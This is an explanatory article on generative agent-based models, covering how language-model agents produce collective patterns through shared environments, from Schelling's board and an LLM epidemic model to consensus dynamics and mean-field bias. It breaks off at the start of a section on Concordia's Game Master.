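# Generative agent-based modelling: how language-model agents produce collective behaviour through a shared environment

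## What is a generative agent-based model, and what counts as interaction through a shared state?

A generative agent-based model (GABM) is a computer simulation of many individuals in which a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, decides what each individual does. Researchers use such models to study how a disease spreads, how prices move or how a group uses up a common resource, and they are usually more interested in the population than in any single member. The name came into use in 2023. *Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) used it for a small simulation of a social norm spreading through an organisation, in which conventional code modelled the interactions between people and a language model made their decisions. Agent-based modelling itself is decades older and does not require AI.

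### Schelling's board

An agent-based model (ABM) simulates individuals in their surroundings, with each individual following a rule of behaviour. It has no rule for the population as a whole. The standard example, which can be run with coins on a sheet of paper, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. If at least half of them are of its own kind, the counter stays. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds.

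At the start, 43 counters failed the condition, and the average share of like neighbours was 53 percent for one kind and 46 percent for the other. Schelling moved the failing counters one after another until every counter met the condition. By then the average share of like neighbours had risen to five-sixths for the first kind and four-fifths for the second.

The rule doesn't require that much separation, and a chequerboard arrangement would have satisfied it for every counter. But each move changes two neighbourhoods. A counter that leaves gives its former neighbours of the same kind one fewer like neighbour, and when it arrives it gives any nearby counters of the other kind one more unlike neighbour. Some counters that had met the rule now have to move, and their moves cause others to move. When Schelling worked through the board in a different order, the final map changed but the counters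 still clustered.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that Schelling's model shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, not that they do so in real cities. Schelling was also careful not to suggest that organised discrimination or differences in income mattered less.

The counters affect one another through the board, without exchanging any information. One counter's move changes the board, and that change makes another counter move.

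### A language model in place of the rule

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for one small part of the decision in Schelling's model. It takes a standard program for the model, on a 20-by-20 grid, and changes how a single agent recognises its own kind. An ordinary agent compares two type labels. The altered agent sends a language model a prompt, which is a piece of text to which the model writes a reply. The prompt assigns the agent to a team that likes red or a team that likes blue, and lists a sentence for each neighbour ("Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful"). It then asks the model to call one of two functions for each neighbour, adding one to a tally of similar or different neighbours. The rest of the calculation is the same as in Schelling's model.

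In both the original model and the language-model version, the share of contented agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1 within 60 steps, with no statistically detectable difference between the curves. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the original and 8,917 seconds with the language model.

The simulation with the language model therefore produced the same dynamics at several thousand times the cost. The agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks. A grid of that size and density holds roughly 320 agents, only one of which used the language model, and the experimenters had asked for confidence intervals no wider than 0.1, so one badly behaved agent would hardly have shown up. Their preliminary checks are more informative. Of four models from the same family, the two smallest failed. The smallest consistently called the wrong function when it had to connect the sky with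 the colour blue, and the second smallest got stuck when it had to classify several neighbours at once.

In a full GABM, the language model makes the whole decision. The program describes the situation, and often the person the agent represents, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) define the method this way in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) list its advantages as common sense, cultural knowledge and the ability to play members of particular human groups. Older agent-based models left most of this out because someone would have had to program it. The drawback of using a language model is that researchers can no longer read the decision rule. In Schelling's model, anyone can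 see that the threshold is one half and try one third instead, but researchers have to infer a language model's threshold, if it has one, from its answers, and it may change with the wording of the prompt.

### Memory and the simulation step

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must put any earlier information the model needs back into the prompt. An "agent" in these simulations therefore consists mostly of a description of a person, a record of that person's past, and a procedure for turning both into a prompt when the agent has to make a decision.

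The best-known early design is Smallville, a simulated village of 25 residents that Park, Morris and colleagues ran on the ChatGPT model of the time (*Generative Agents*, 2023). Each resident has a memory stream, a dated list of sentences about what the resident has seen, done, planned and concluded. The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the program scores each memory for how recently the resident last used it, how important the language model rates it (from 1 to 10) and how closely it resembles the current situation. The program adds the three scores with equal weight and copies the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

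In Smallville, a central server keeps a file that records where every resident is, what they are doing and which object they are using. At each time step, the server sends each resident a description of the people and objects within visual range. The language model then produces an action in words, and the server updates the file. A further call to the language model determines how the action changes objects. For example, if a resident is "making espresso for a customer", the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". In Concordia, the Google DeepMind library that Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced, a separate entity called the Game Master interprets the actions.

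### World state, observation and message

With this machinery in view, the main terms can have fairly exact meanings.

The world state is everything the simulation records about the environment at a given moment, including locations, stocks, prices and past events. An observation is the part of the world state that one agent sees before acting. An agent's memory is separate from both. *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy* (Parunak, 2005) distinguishes an agent's internal state, which is hidden from other agents, from the environment's state, which any agent with suitable sensors can read.

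Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, writes the resulting loop in symbols. Let $m_t$ be the state of the shared medium at step $t$. Agent $j$ takes an action $a_j$, and an update rule $U$ produces the next state:

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_j)$$

Another agent $i$ then sees $O_i(m_{t+1})$, the part of $m_{t+1}$ visible to it, and responds with $R_i(O_i(m_{t+1}))$, which is the next action to go into $U$. The loop has no term for anything that $j$ tells $i$. In Paredes García's theory, $R_i$ is a fixed function of the current observation, which describes Schelling's counters well but language-model agents less well. A language-model agent's reply can vary between calls on identical input. It also depends on memory, so a change in the world may affect an agent many steps after the agent saw it.

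State-mediated interaction is influence that travels only by this route, from $a_j$ through $U$ and $O_i$ to agent $i$. A direct message is text that $j$ addresses to $i$ and that the simulation delivers to $i$ as such. (Somewhere in the computer the message is of course also stored data. What sets it apart is the address and the delivery.)

Stigmergy is a narrower idea than state-mediated interaction, although people often use the word for both. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in the 1950s to explain how termites build nests without a plan or a supervisor. Francis Heylighen, in *Stigmergy*, defines it as "coordination of actions through the traces of past activity". An action leaves a mark in some medium, and the mark prompts another action, possibly much later and by an individual who never met the first. Heylighen contrasts this with a flock, where each bird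 aligns with neighbours it can currently sense. In a simulated flock, the birds' positions are part of the world state, so a bird that turns influences the others through that state, but this is not stigmergy because the bird leaves no trace. Schelling's counters are more like the birds than the termites. Two farmers who drain the same well are not an example of stigmergy either, because they affect each other through its water level without coordinating their actions.

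An emergent pattern is a regularity of the whole system that no agent's instructions state and no rule of the environment imposes directly. *SocioVerse2* (2026) applied Schelling's model to Chicago, using census data and a language model to judge whether each household is satisfied and, if not, where it should move. The program also limits how many households may enter a district and how many moves each racial group may make, and it excludes destinations above a ceiling for the household's own race, all to prevent runaway sorting. One aim of the study is to find out whether segregation stops rising at the level the census records. These limits could stop the rise on their own, so the stopping point would count as emergent only if it also appeared without them. Similarly, the division of labour in an orchestrated system is not emergent, because a coordinator assigns the tasks.

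### Three kinds of shared medium

Biologists distinguish traces that are part of the work itself from traces that are separate signals. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) takes examples of both from the literature. A half-built column is part of the work and prompts its own completion, whereas a pheromone trail is a signal laid down alongside the work. For simulations with language models, it is more useful to distinguish traces by what an agent finds in the medium: a published statistic, a stock or price, or a written trace.

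Agents can interact through a published statistic that summarises what others have done. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and coworkers on the growth of an online social network. Agents join one at a time. Each newcomer sees a list of all users and their friend counts, then picks a few to connect to, which changes the counts for whoever joins next. The network formed a few hubs with spokes, unlike the networks that grow when newcomers favour users who already have many friends. The cause was the users' names, which were random strings of three characters. The language model tended to choose some strings over others. When the experimenters reshuffled the names at every step, the network came much closer to the expected form. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had somehow captured human social behaviour. That seems generous, since with the names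 scrambled, the friend count was almost the only thing left to choose by. The experiment does show that an irrelevant detail in what agents observe can shape a whole network when it affects hundreds of decisions.

A stock or a price differs from a statistic because it can constrain agents who pay no attention to it. If one Smallville resident uses up the breakfast ingredients, the refrigerator is empty for the next person, whether or not that person has noticed. In Parunak's example of road traffic, drivers choose routes by congestion, which results directly from other drivers' choices, and by tolls, which are an added signal. Traffic spreads more evenly over the roads, although no driver aims at that.

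Language models make the most difference when traces are written. In Heylighen's example, a reader of a Wikipedia article sees a gap and fills it, and the new version prompts the next reader to make a correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists counterparts for software agents, such as shared documents, code repositories and task queues. In a classic agent-based model, a trace is typically a number or a flag whose meaning the programmer has fixed, but a language-model agent can leave any sentence, including a request or an order, and the next agent may act on it.

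### Borderline cases

That freedom makes a written trace hard to distinguish from a message. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), simulated residents decide at each step whether to move to another block of the city and whether to post on a public message board or like someone's post. After every step, the program ranks the posts by likes and deletes the bottom half. The board is formally part of the world state and posts have no addressee, but residents can write anything they would put in a message. A post therefore counts as state-mediated interaction, but it works like a message, so a pattern that depends on posts is poor evidence that agents can do without communication. Residents also affect each other without words, because each block has a limited capacity and a resident who moves in leaves less room for others. To find out which channel produces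 a given pattern, an experimenter would have to run an ablation, in which the board is switched off but residents can still move.

A prompt can also present an observation as a message. In the altered Schelling model of Blando and colleagues, the prompt presents "Sky is beautiful" as a message from a neighbour, but the program attaches this fixed label to every agent of one type, so reading it amounts to observing a colour.

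Smallville's residents influence each other through both direct messages and a shared state. In its most famous result, one resident, Isabella, started out planning to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 residents knew about it, and five of the twelve she had invited turned up. Park and colleagues traced each resident's knowledge to a specific conversation in that resident's memory, so the news travelled by direct message. The party is therefore a good demonstration of information spreading through conversation, but not a pure case of influence through a shared state.

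Smallville's residents also interact through the shared state. For example, they wait outside an occupied bathroom without anyone asking them to. In the college dormitory, however, some residents walked in while someone else was inside. The bathroom had room for one person, but its description said "dorm bathroom", and the language model apparently treated it as the usual kind with space for several. Park and colleagues suggest relabelling it a "one-person bathroom". In Schelling's model, the code keeps agents out of occupied squares, whereas here one resident's influence on the next depended on the wording of the observation.

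### Why the distinction matters

Agents that cannot send each other messages can still influence one another through a shared state, as Schelling's counters show, so what they do in common need not come from the prompt or the language model they share. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) found the same with language models in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave two agents half of a calculation each and no means of sending messages. Both agents reached the answer in 49 of 50 runs (47 in an independent rebuild) when they shared storage, and in none when each had a private store. An experimenter who wants independent agents therefore has to separate what they can read and change, as well as cutting the messages between them.

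## How can a shared state alone turn separate decisions into a collective pattern?

Separate decisions form a collective pattern when they change what agents observe before they decide again. In Paredes García's version of this loop, one agent acts and another responds. Most simulations have everyone act within the same step, which takes a little more notation. Let $s_t$ be the world state at step $t$. Agent $i$, one of $N$ agents, receives the observation

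$$o_{i,t} = O_i(s_t)$$

The action that the language model returns is a random draw with probabilities $\pi_i$ that depend on the observation and on the agent's memory $h_{i,t}$:

$$a_{i,t} \sim \pi_i(\,\cdot \mid o_{i,t}, h_{i,t})$$

The environment combines all the actions into the next state, from which the next observations come:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, a_{1,t}, \ldots, a_{N,t})$$

Even without direct messages, each of a hundred agents can therefore affect all the others by the following step.

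The loop's effect depends on how agents respond to a change. Feedback is damping when their responses counteract the change, as when drivers avoid a congested road and the congestion eases. It is reinforcing when their responses add to the change, as when diners pick the restaurant that already looks full. Damping feedback may not settle the system if agents' observations are out of date, because they keep correcting a problem that has already passed, like someone adjusting a shower whose hot water takes ten seconds to arrive.

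### Damping feedback in an epidemic

The epidemic model in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of damping with a delay. It simulates a town called Dewberry Hollow during an outbreak of a virus called Catasat. Both names are invented so that the language model would not associate them with a real place or disease. Once a day, for each resident, the program asks GPT-3.5 whether that person should stay at home all day, and why.

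The prompt gives the resident's name, age and personality traits, followed by a short biography saying that the resident likes the town, has friends there and goes to the office every day. It also lists the resident's "relevant memories", which always include a sentence about going to work to earn money. Unlike Smallville, the program keeps no record of what a resident thought or did on earlier days, because storing and retrieving one would have taken too much computation. In the notation above, $h_{i,t}$ is absent, so the past can influence a decision only through the present state of the town.

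Williams and colleagues varied the rest of the prompt. In the base run, it contains nothing about health. In the self-health condition, it adds one of three sentences: the resident feels normal, has a light cough, or has a fever and a cough. In the full-feedback condition, it also describes an airborne virus of unknown deadliness, mentions scientists' warnings of a potential epidemic, and gives a newspaper figure for the percentage of the town that caught the virus the day before.

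The main experiments had 100 residents and ten runs per condition. Two residents are infected at the start, according to the follow-up paper, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026). Anyone who goes out meets up to five others, and each meeting between an infected and a susceptible resident passes on the virus with probability 0.1. An infection lasts six days, after which the resident is immune. For the first two days, an infected resident feels normal but can already infect others. The resident then has a light cough on day three, a fever and cough on days four and five, and a light cough again on day six.

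In the base run, residents kept going to work, daily cases rose and fell in a single bell-shaped curve, and the virus infected almost everyone. Conventional epidemic models produce the same curve. When residents knew their own symptoms, many stayed at home while ill and the peak was lower. When residents also had the newspaper, healthy ones began to stay at home too as cases rose. Total cases and the highest peak fell, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. Some of these runs had one wave and others had several of different sizes.

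The arithmetic behind these results is short. Early on, when nearly everyone is susceptible and everyone goes out, one case causes on average

$$5 \text{ contacts} \times 0.1 \times 6 \text{ days} = 3$$

new infections. Epidemiologists call this number $R_0$. An outbreak grows while each case causes more than one other and shrinks when each causes fewer.

Suppose now that every resident stays at home on half of all days, chosen at random. In the original program, a resident who goes out draws up to five partners from the others who are also out, so with 50 people outside, each still meets five. Staying at home reduces the days on which an infected resident meets anyone from six to three, but doesn't change the number of meetings on each of those days. One case then causes $5 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ others, and the outbreak still grows. If halving the number of people outside also halved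 each person's daily meetings, one case would cause $2.5 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.75$ others, and the outbreak would die out.

So whether the same amount of caution stops the virus can depend on a line of code that residents never see. This also matters for later versions of the model. *Crowd* (2024), a software framework for simulating social networks, includes a reimplementation in which residents meet their fixed neighbours on a network instead of random partners. If residents don't meet anyone else in place of neighbours who stay at home, those who go out have fewer contacts as more people stay in.

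The same arithmetic explains why responding to symptoms alone has a limited effect. Even if every resident with a cough stayed at home, each infected resident would still have two symptom-free days in which to infect others. They would cause an average of $5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 1$ new infection, which is only just low enough to stop early growth. If a third of the residents who feel well also stay at home, the average falls to about 0.67. The newspaper can produce that extra caution, since it is the only part of the prompt through which one resident's infection can affect a healthy resident's decision.

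The newspaper's figure lags behind the spread of the virus, however. The prompt presents it as the number of infections caught yesterday, but the program counts residents who have reached the fourth day of their infection. By the time the figure starts to rise, those residents have been infecting others for days. When it falls, residents go back to work, and if enough of them are still susceptible, the virus starts to spread again before the increase appears in the newspaper. Several waves can therefore arise even though no prompt mentions a wave and each resident considers only the current day.

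Williams and colleagues also ran the full-feedback version with 1,000 residents. It produced a single wave when $R_0$ was 3 and several waves when $R_0$ was 2 or 2.5, probably because a fast outbreak infects more of the susceptible residents before caution takes hold, leaving fewer for a second wave. In all these runs, the epidemic ended with far fewer cases than residents.

The thousand-resident data also indicate the decision rule that GPT-3.5 was in effect following. Williams and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the odds of a yes-or-no answer, to about 67,000 daily decisions. Symptoms alone accounted for little of the variation, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of fit) of 0.12. Adding the newspaper figure raised it to 0.41. Further rises in the figure had less effect. If the regression measures the figure in percentage points, as the prompt does, a rise from 0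 to 1 percent multiplied the odds of staying at home by about 28, while a rise from 2 to 3 percent only doubled them. A light cough kept residents at home slightly more reliably than a fever with a cough, which is not how one would expect people to behave.

One weakness of the comparison between conditions is that full feedback adds both a changing case count and a fixed warning about an unknown virus. The warning alone could lower attendance at work and flatten the curve, but it could not make attendance follow the case count, as it did in the regression. I would therefore attribute the waves to the case count, though an ablation that kept the warning and froze the count would have tested this more directly. How strongly residents react also depends on the prompt's wording, as Williams and Hosseinichimeh found, and on the language model. *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026),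 a Virginia Tech dissertation that shares the original paper's main title, found several-fold differences in the size of personality effects across 21 model configurations.

### Reinforcing feedback in an office

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, from the same Virginia Tech group, built a deliberately simple office model as a teaching example, in which workers choose between blue and green shirts. Unlike caution about a virus, a dress norm can reinforce itself. Each worker who changes to green makes green look more usual to the rest, and if the others prefer to fit in, more of them change.

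Whether a small majority grows depends on how strongly people respond to it. De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this for language models. They showed an agent the opinions of its peers on a choice between two options, with no information in favour of either, and recorded which option the agent adopted. Let $m$ be the share of peers holding one opinion minus the share holding the other, so that $m = 0$ is a tie and $m = 1$ is unanimity. The probability of adopting the first opinion followed the curve

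$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

Here $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to $1$, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is around a tie. De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force.

In an imaginary office, 20 people follow this curve when they choose a green or blue shirt each morning, having seen what everyone wore the day before. If 11 wore green and 9 wore blue, green's lead is $m = 0.1$. With $\beta = 2$, the expected number in green is 12 the next day, then about 14, 16 and 18 or 19, and it levels off just below 20. With $\beta = 0.5$, the lead halves each day and the office drifts back to an even split. Near a tie, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is almost equal to $\beta m$, so each round multiplies a small lead by $\beta$. The dividing line between growth and decline is therefore $\beta = 1$. Just above it, at $\beta = 1.03$, the group settles at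 a split of roughly 65% to 35%.

If the office starts at exactly 10 to 10, $m = 0$, so everyone has even odds and the expected split is still 10 to 10. But twenty even-odds choices produce another exact tie less than one time in five, so chance soon creates a small majority for one colour. With $\beta$ above 1, the feedback enlarges that majority. We can predict that the office will end up nearly uniform, but not which colour most people will wear. This happens even though nobody wants uniformity for its own sake or tells anyone else what to wear.

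De Marzo and colleagues also simulated groups of 50 language-model agents, with 20 simulations per model. Of the five models they plotted, some reached full agreement in every simulation and the others never did. One would expect this split if some models lie above the threshold and others below it.

### When one average can stand in for everyone

Simulating such populations is slow and expensive. In 2023, one run of an epidemic with 1,000 residents could take more than 90 hours and cost about $20 in language-model calls, which is a lot when a model has many settings to explore. Prices have since fallen, but researchers also want larger populations. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tries to avoid most of the calls by querying a language model a few hundred to a few thousand times, fitting a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to its answers, and using that formula to compute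 the decisions in the simulation.

This involves two simplifications. First, a fitted substitute replaces each language-model agent. Then, in the mean-field model, a single average agent replaces the whole population of substitutes. Itkin mostly analyses the errors from this averaging, comparing the average agent with a population of fitted substitutes rather than a population of language models. This comparison doesn't test whether the substitutes respond as the language model would, which depends on the fit.

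Averaging works well when everybody sees the same number. Let $x_{i,t}$ be some quantity belonging to agent $i$, and let $g_t$ be its average over the population, which every agent observes. Itkin considers agents who carry over a fraction $a$ of their own previous value, respond to the average through a function $f$, and add some random variation $\xi_{i,t}$ of their own:

$$x_{i,t+1} = a\,x_{i,t} + f(g_t) + \xi_{i,t}$$

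Averaging both sides over all $N$ agents gives

$$g_{t+1} = a\,g_t + f(g_t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_{i,t}$$

Averaging over the agents leaves $f(g_t)$ unchanged because it is the same for every agent. The population therefore differs from the average agent only by the last term. If the individual variations are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes the error ten times smaller. This holds for any $f$, since every agent evaluates it at the same point.

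The case count in Dewberry Hollow's newspaper is a number of this sort. Itkin collected 462 decisions from the language model DeepSeek on the original epidemic prompt and fitted a formula to them. The formula had the same form as the regression of Williams and colleagues but flattened even more at high case counts. Itkin then put it into a conventional epidemic model. Compared with a run without feedback, the peak was about a seventh as high and the epidemic lasted roughly twice as long. There was one wave at a high $R_0$ and several at a low one. As the simulated population grew, the average agent came closer to the formula. The agreement with the original results is good evidence that a flattening response to a published case count is enough to produce the waves. However, none of the residents in these runs was a language model, so the runs could not reproduce any GPT-3.5 behaviour that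 the formula leaves out.

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ result covers one step. Over many steps, the total error depends on the feedback. It stays bounded if each step shrinks a deviation by some factor, but it can grow geometrically if each step enlarges the deviation. In the extreme case, the office with 10 green and 10 blue shirts, the average agent stays at $m = 0$ forever while the actual office moves to one colour. More workers make the initial imbalance smaller and delay the outcome, but the average agent still predicts the wrong outcome.

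### Communities and neighbours

Now suppose that Dewberry Hollow has five districts, each with its own newspaper that everyone there reads, and that each newspaper makes an independent error in the case count. If one paper prints double the true figure, all its readers are too cautious, and adding a thousand more readers doesn't correct the error. The errors cancel only across newspapers, so with $B$ communities the remaining error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{B}$, regardless of how many people are in each. Itkin calls this remaining error a floor. A modeller can remove it by calculating a separate average for each community and then combining the averages.

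On social media, which of these situations holds depends on the recommender, the program that selects posts for each user. OASIS, a simulator of social media with up to a million agents, can either rank posts by popularity on a single list for all users or fill each user's feed according to interests. Itkin fitted a response rule to 800 DeepSeek decisions and used it under each setting. With the single list, the average agent's error almost disappeared as the population grew. With interest-based feeds, the error stayed at a minimum level that fell only as the number of communities rose. Both settings used the same fitted agents, which gave more weight to their own earlier opinion than to the feed.

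Agents who see only their neighbours are even harder to represent with an average, because their behaviour depends on who is next to whom, and an average leaves that out. If half the residents of a town move towards one opinion and the other half towards its opposite, the average opinion stays at zero while the town splits in two. Itkin found this problem in substitute models fitted to AgentSociety, a simulated city whose agents have long memories. The average agent could not represent the division between groups at all, and its error grew when agents gained more connections as the population grew.

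Smallville's Valentine's party is a more everyday example, although the news there travelled by conversation. Itkin again used DeepSeek's answers to fit formulas for whether a resident passes on an invitation and whether an invited resident attends, then ran them on an invented network of acquaintances. When residents had about six acquaintances each, the news reached an average of 11.4 of the 25, compared with 13 in the original. When every informed resident could talk to everyone, it reached all 25. The match between 11.4 and 13 is weak evidence for the model, because the reach ranged from about 7 with four acquaintances each to about 19 with ten, and Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network. But the gap between 25 and 13 is large enough to show that limiting contact to neighbours restricts how far news spreads.

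### The bias from a curved response

If each resident misreads the newspaper independently, some read too high a number and others too low. In a large town these reading errors cancel out, but the resulting errors in behaviour may not.

In a hypothetical town, 20 percent of residents stay at home when they read that 1 percent of the town is newly infected, 60 percent when they read 2 percent, and 70 percent when they read 3 percent. The true figure is 2 percent, so if everyone reads it correctly, 60 percent stay at home. If half the town reads 1 percent and the other half reads 3 percent, the average reading is still 2 percent, but only 45 percent stay at home, the average of 20 and 70. This is because the share staying at home falls by 40 points among those who read too low a figure and rises by only 10 among those who read too high a figure. The 15-point shortfall would be the same in a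 town of a hundred people or a million.

The general version takes three steps. Let the true signal be $g$, and let agent $i$ perceive $g + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, average zero and have variance $\tau^2$. For small errors, a smooth response is approximately

$$f(g + \varepsilon_i) \approx f(g) + f'(g)\,\varepsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(g)\,\varepsilon_i^2$$

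where $f'$ is the slope of the response and $f''$ its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Now average over a large population. The middle term disappears because the errors average zero. The last term stays, because squares are never negative and $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages $\tau^2$. The population's average response therefore differs from $f(g)$ by a bias

$$b \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(g)\,\tau^2$$

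This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. A straight-line response has no bias because it has no curvature. An S-shaped response has no bias exactly at its midpoint, where the opposite bends on either side cancel out. A response that is flattening out, like the residents' response to high case counts, has a negative bias.

The bias also sets a limit to the benefit of a larger population. Let $v$ be the variance of the agents' responses that results from their misperceptions. The random part of the error is about $\sqrt{v/N}$ and shrinks as agents join, while the bias stays where it is. The two are equal when

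$$N^* = \frac{v}{b^2}$$

Below $N^*$, which Itkin calls the knee, adding agents improves the average agent's accuracy. Well above it, adding agents makes hardly any difference. In the made-up town, the responses of 20 and 70 percent have a variance of 625 and the bias is 15, so the knee is at about three residents. The town is an extreme case, but a modeller can calculate the knee for any fitted response before running a simulation.

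### Tests with fitted responses

Itkin tested these ideas on decisions from EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households choose each month whether to work and how much to consume. DeepSeek answered the household prompts, and Itkin fitted one curve to its work decisions and another to its consumption. Populations of households that followed these curves then received a signal in one of three forms: the same value for every household, a value with a separate error for each household, or a value with an error shared within each community. The private and community errors had the same variance, so any difference between the results in those two cases had to come from sharing the error.

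Itkin had written down five predictions for each curve. All five held for consumption, which responds almost linearly. The error of the average agent fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with a common signal and with private errors. With community errors, it stayed at a floor that fell as $1/\sqrt{B}$, and using a separate average for each community corrected this.

Two of the five predictions failed for the work decision, whose curve flattens strongly. With private errors, the average agent's error stayed at 0.018 as the population grew from 100 to 3,200. With community errors, going from 5 to 80 communities should have reduced the error floor by a factor of 4, but reduced it by a factor of only 1.93. Itkin explained both failures afterwards with a bias calculated from the fitted curve. This bias is 0.018, the same as the error that did not shrink, and including it changes the predicted reduction from a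 factor of 4 to about 2.0. A population of 100 is already past the knee of the work curve, which is at about 29 agents, compared with about 25,000 for consumption.

The simulated households followed the fitted curve, and Itkin calculated the bias from that same curve, so the agreement between the two results confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether the curve describes DeepSeek well. The test does show that a response taken from a real language model can be curved enough for the bias to matter in a population of ordinary size, which one could not have known from the algebra alone.

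Itkin repeated the exercise with thirteen sets of responses to test how much the results depend on the model. The sets came from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models, with and without prompts that asked for reasoning. Three predictions held in twelve of the sets: errors average out under a common signal, community errors leave some error that doesn't average out, and separate community averages reduce this remaining error. The exception was GPT-4o mini, the smallest model tested, for which separate averages reduced the error by less than the factor of two that Itkin had set as the criterion.

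Whether private errors averaged out depended on the model. At one end, the bias was about 0.0001 and the error fell about fivefold as the population grew. At the other, the bias was 0.018 and the error did not fall. The knee ranged from about 100,000 agents down to about 140. Itkin read the figure of 140 off the simulated errors for the DeepSeek responses, but the formula gives 29 for the same responses, so these knees are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Twelve out of thirteen is weaker support for the three shared predictions than it may seem, because they follow from averaging for almost any smooth response. The variation in curvature is the more important finding, because nobody could have derived it. It means that replacing one language model with another can change the size of a mean-field model's error, even when every agent observes the same things as before.

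Itkin registered the predictions in advance but stored each one in the project's repository together with its result, and acknowledges that the record therefore cannot prove the predictions came first.

### A list or a tally

In their consensus experiment, De Marzo and colleagues found that a given language model can reach agreement only in groups up to a critical size. They put this size at about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B and at 1,000 or more for more capable models. But the threshold derived above does not include group size. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, a small majority grows whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. A critical size can therefore exist only if $\beta$ falls as the group grows.

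Itkin suspected that the agents were losing count. In these experiments, an agent sees its peers' opinions as a list, with one entry per peer. A majority of 1,100 in a list of 2,000 is harder to assess than a majority of 11 in a list of 20, although the proportions are the same. To test this, Itkin gave six models the original prompt with lists of different lengths. All six handled a three-to-one majority at every length, but they differed on weak majorities. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly, and DeepSeek's $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9 throughout. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, $\beta$ fell as the list grew.

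Itkin used these fitted curves to calculate a critical size of about 900 for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for each of the other two, and found none for the models whose $\beta$ held steady. A critical size exists when $\beta$ eventually drops below 1, so GPT-4o had one and DeepSeek did not, even though GPT-4o's $\beta$ was as high as 7, well above DeepSeek's.

Itkin then kept the list in the observation but added a sentence giving the number of peers who held each opinion. GPT-4o's $\beta$ stopped falling, and its predicted critical size went from about 900 to no limit. DeepSeek, which had not been miscounting, responded as before. The peers' opinions and the decision were the same in both versions, so the added sentence alone changed the predicted outcome for a large group from lasting disagreement to consensus.

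This prediction about groups rests on single decisions. Itkin asked GPT-4o what one agent would do when shown a list or a tally, fitted a curve to the answers, and used that curve to run the group dynamics. Itkin did not run a group of a thousand GPT-4o agents. The absolute sizes deserve particular caution, since Itkin's figure of 1,600 for Llama 3.3 is about thirty times the one De Marzo and colleagues report for Llama 3. Itkin attributes the gap partly to the different model version and partly to a method that overestimates $\beta$ in small groups.

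The counting explanation is also less certain than the effect. The tally made the prompt a sentence longer, so Itkin ran a control in which GPT-4o only had to name the more common opinion, without adopting one. Its $\beta$ also did not fall with group size in that control, which Itkin takes as support for the counting explanation. If GPT-4o had only the list, however, the result counts against it, because the model could find the majority in a long list when that was the whole task and had difficulty only when it also had to choose an opinion. The tally would then have helped by making the majority more prominent in the decision, not by removing the need to count. Running the control with and without the tally would separate these explanations. Running a group of more than 900 GPT-4o agents, once with lists and once with tallies, would test the prediction itself.

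## How does Concordia keep a shared world and turn actions into events?

In Dewberry Hollow, residents either stayed at home or went out, so a few lines of code could compute how their choices affected the town. Concordia lets agents attempt anything they can put into words. A fisher might cast a net, mend a neighbour's boat or spread a rumour that the lake is poisoned, and no programmer can write an update rule for every action in advance. In Concordia, the Game Master therefore implements both the update rule $U$ and the observation functions $O_i$, using code combined with calls to a language model.

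The name "Game Master" comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. A player might say that a character tries to climb a wall, and the Game Master, another person at the table, says whether the climb succeeds and what the character sees from the top. Concordia works the same way in text. Actions, events and observations are all English strings in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a Concordia study of how language models reason about other minds. The agents, or players, never change the world state themselves, but describe what they are trying to do, and the Game Master determines what happens.

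### The Game Master's four duties

In the 2023 design by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the Game Master keeps a consistent world state and tells agents the part of it they can observe. It also decides how their actions affect the world and one another, and resolves conflicts when several agents' actions clash.

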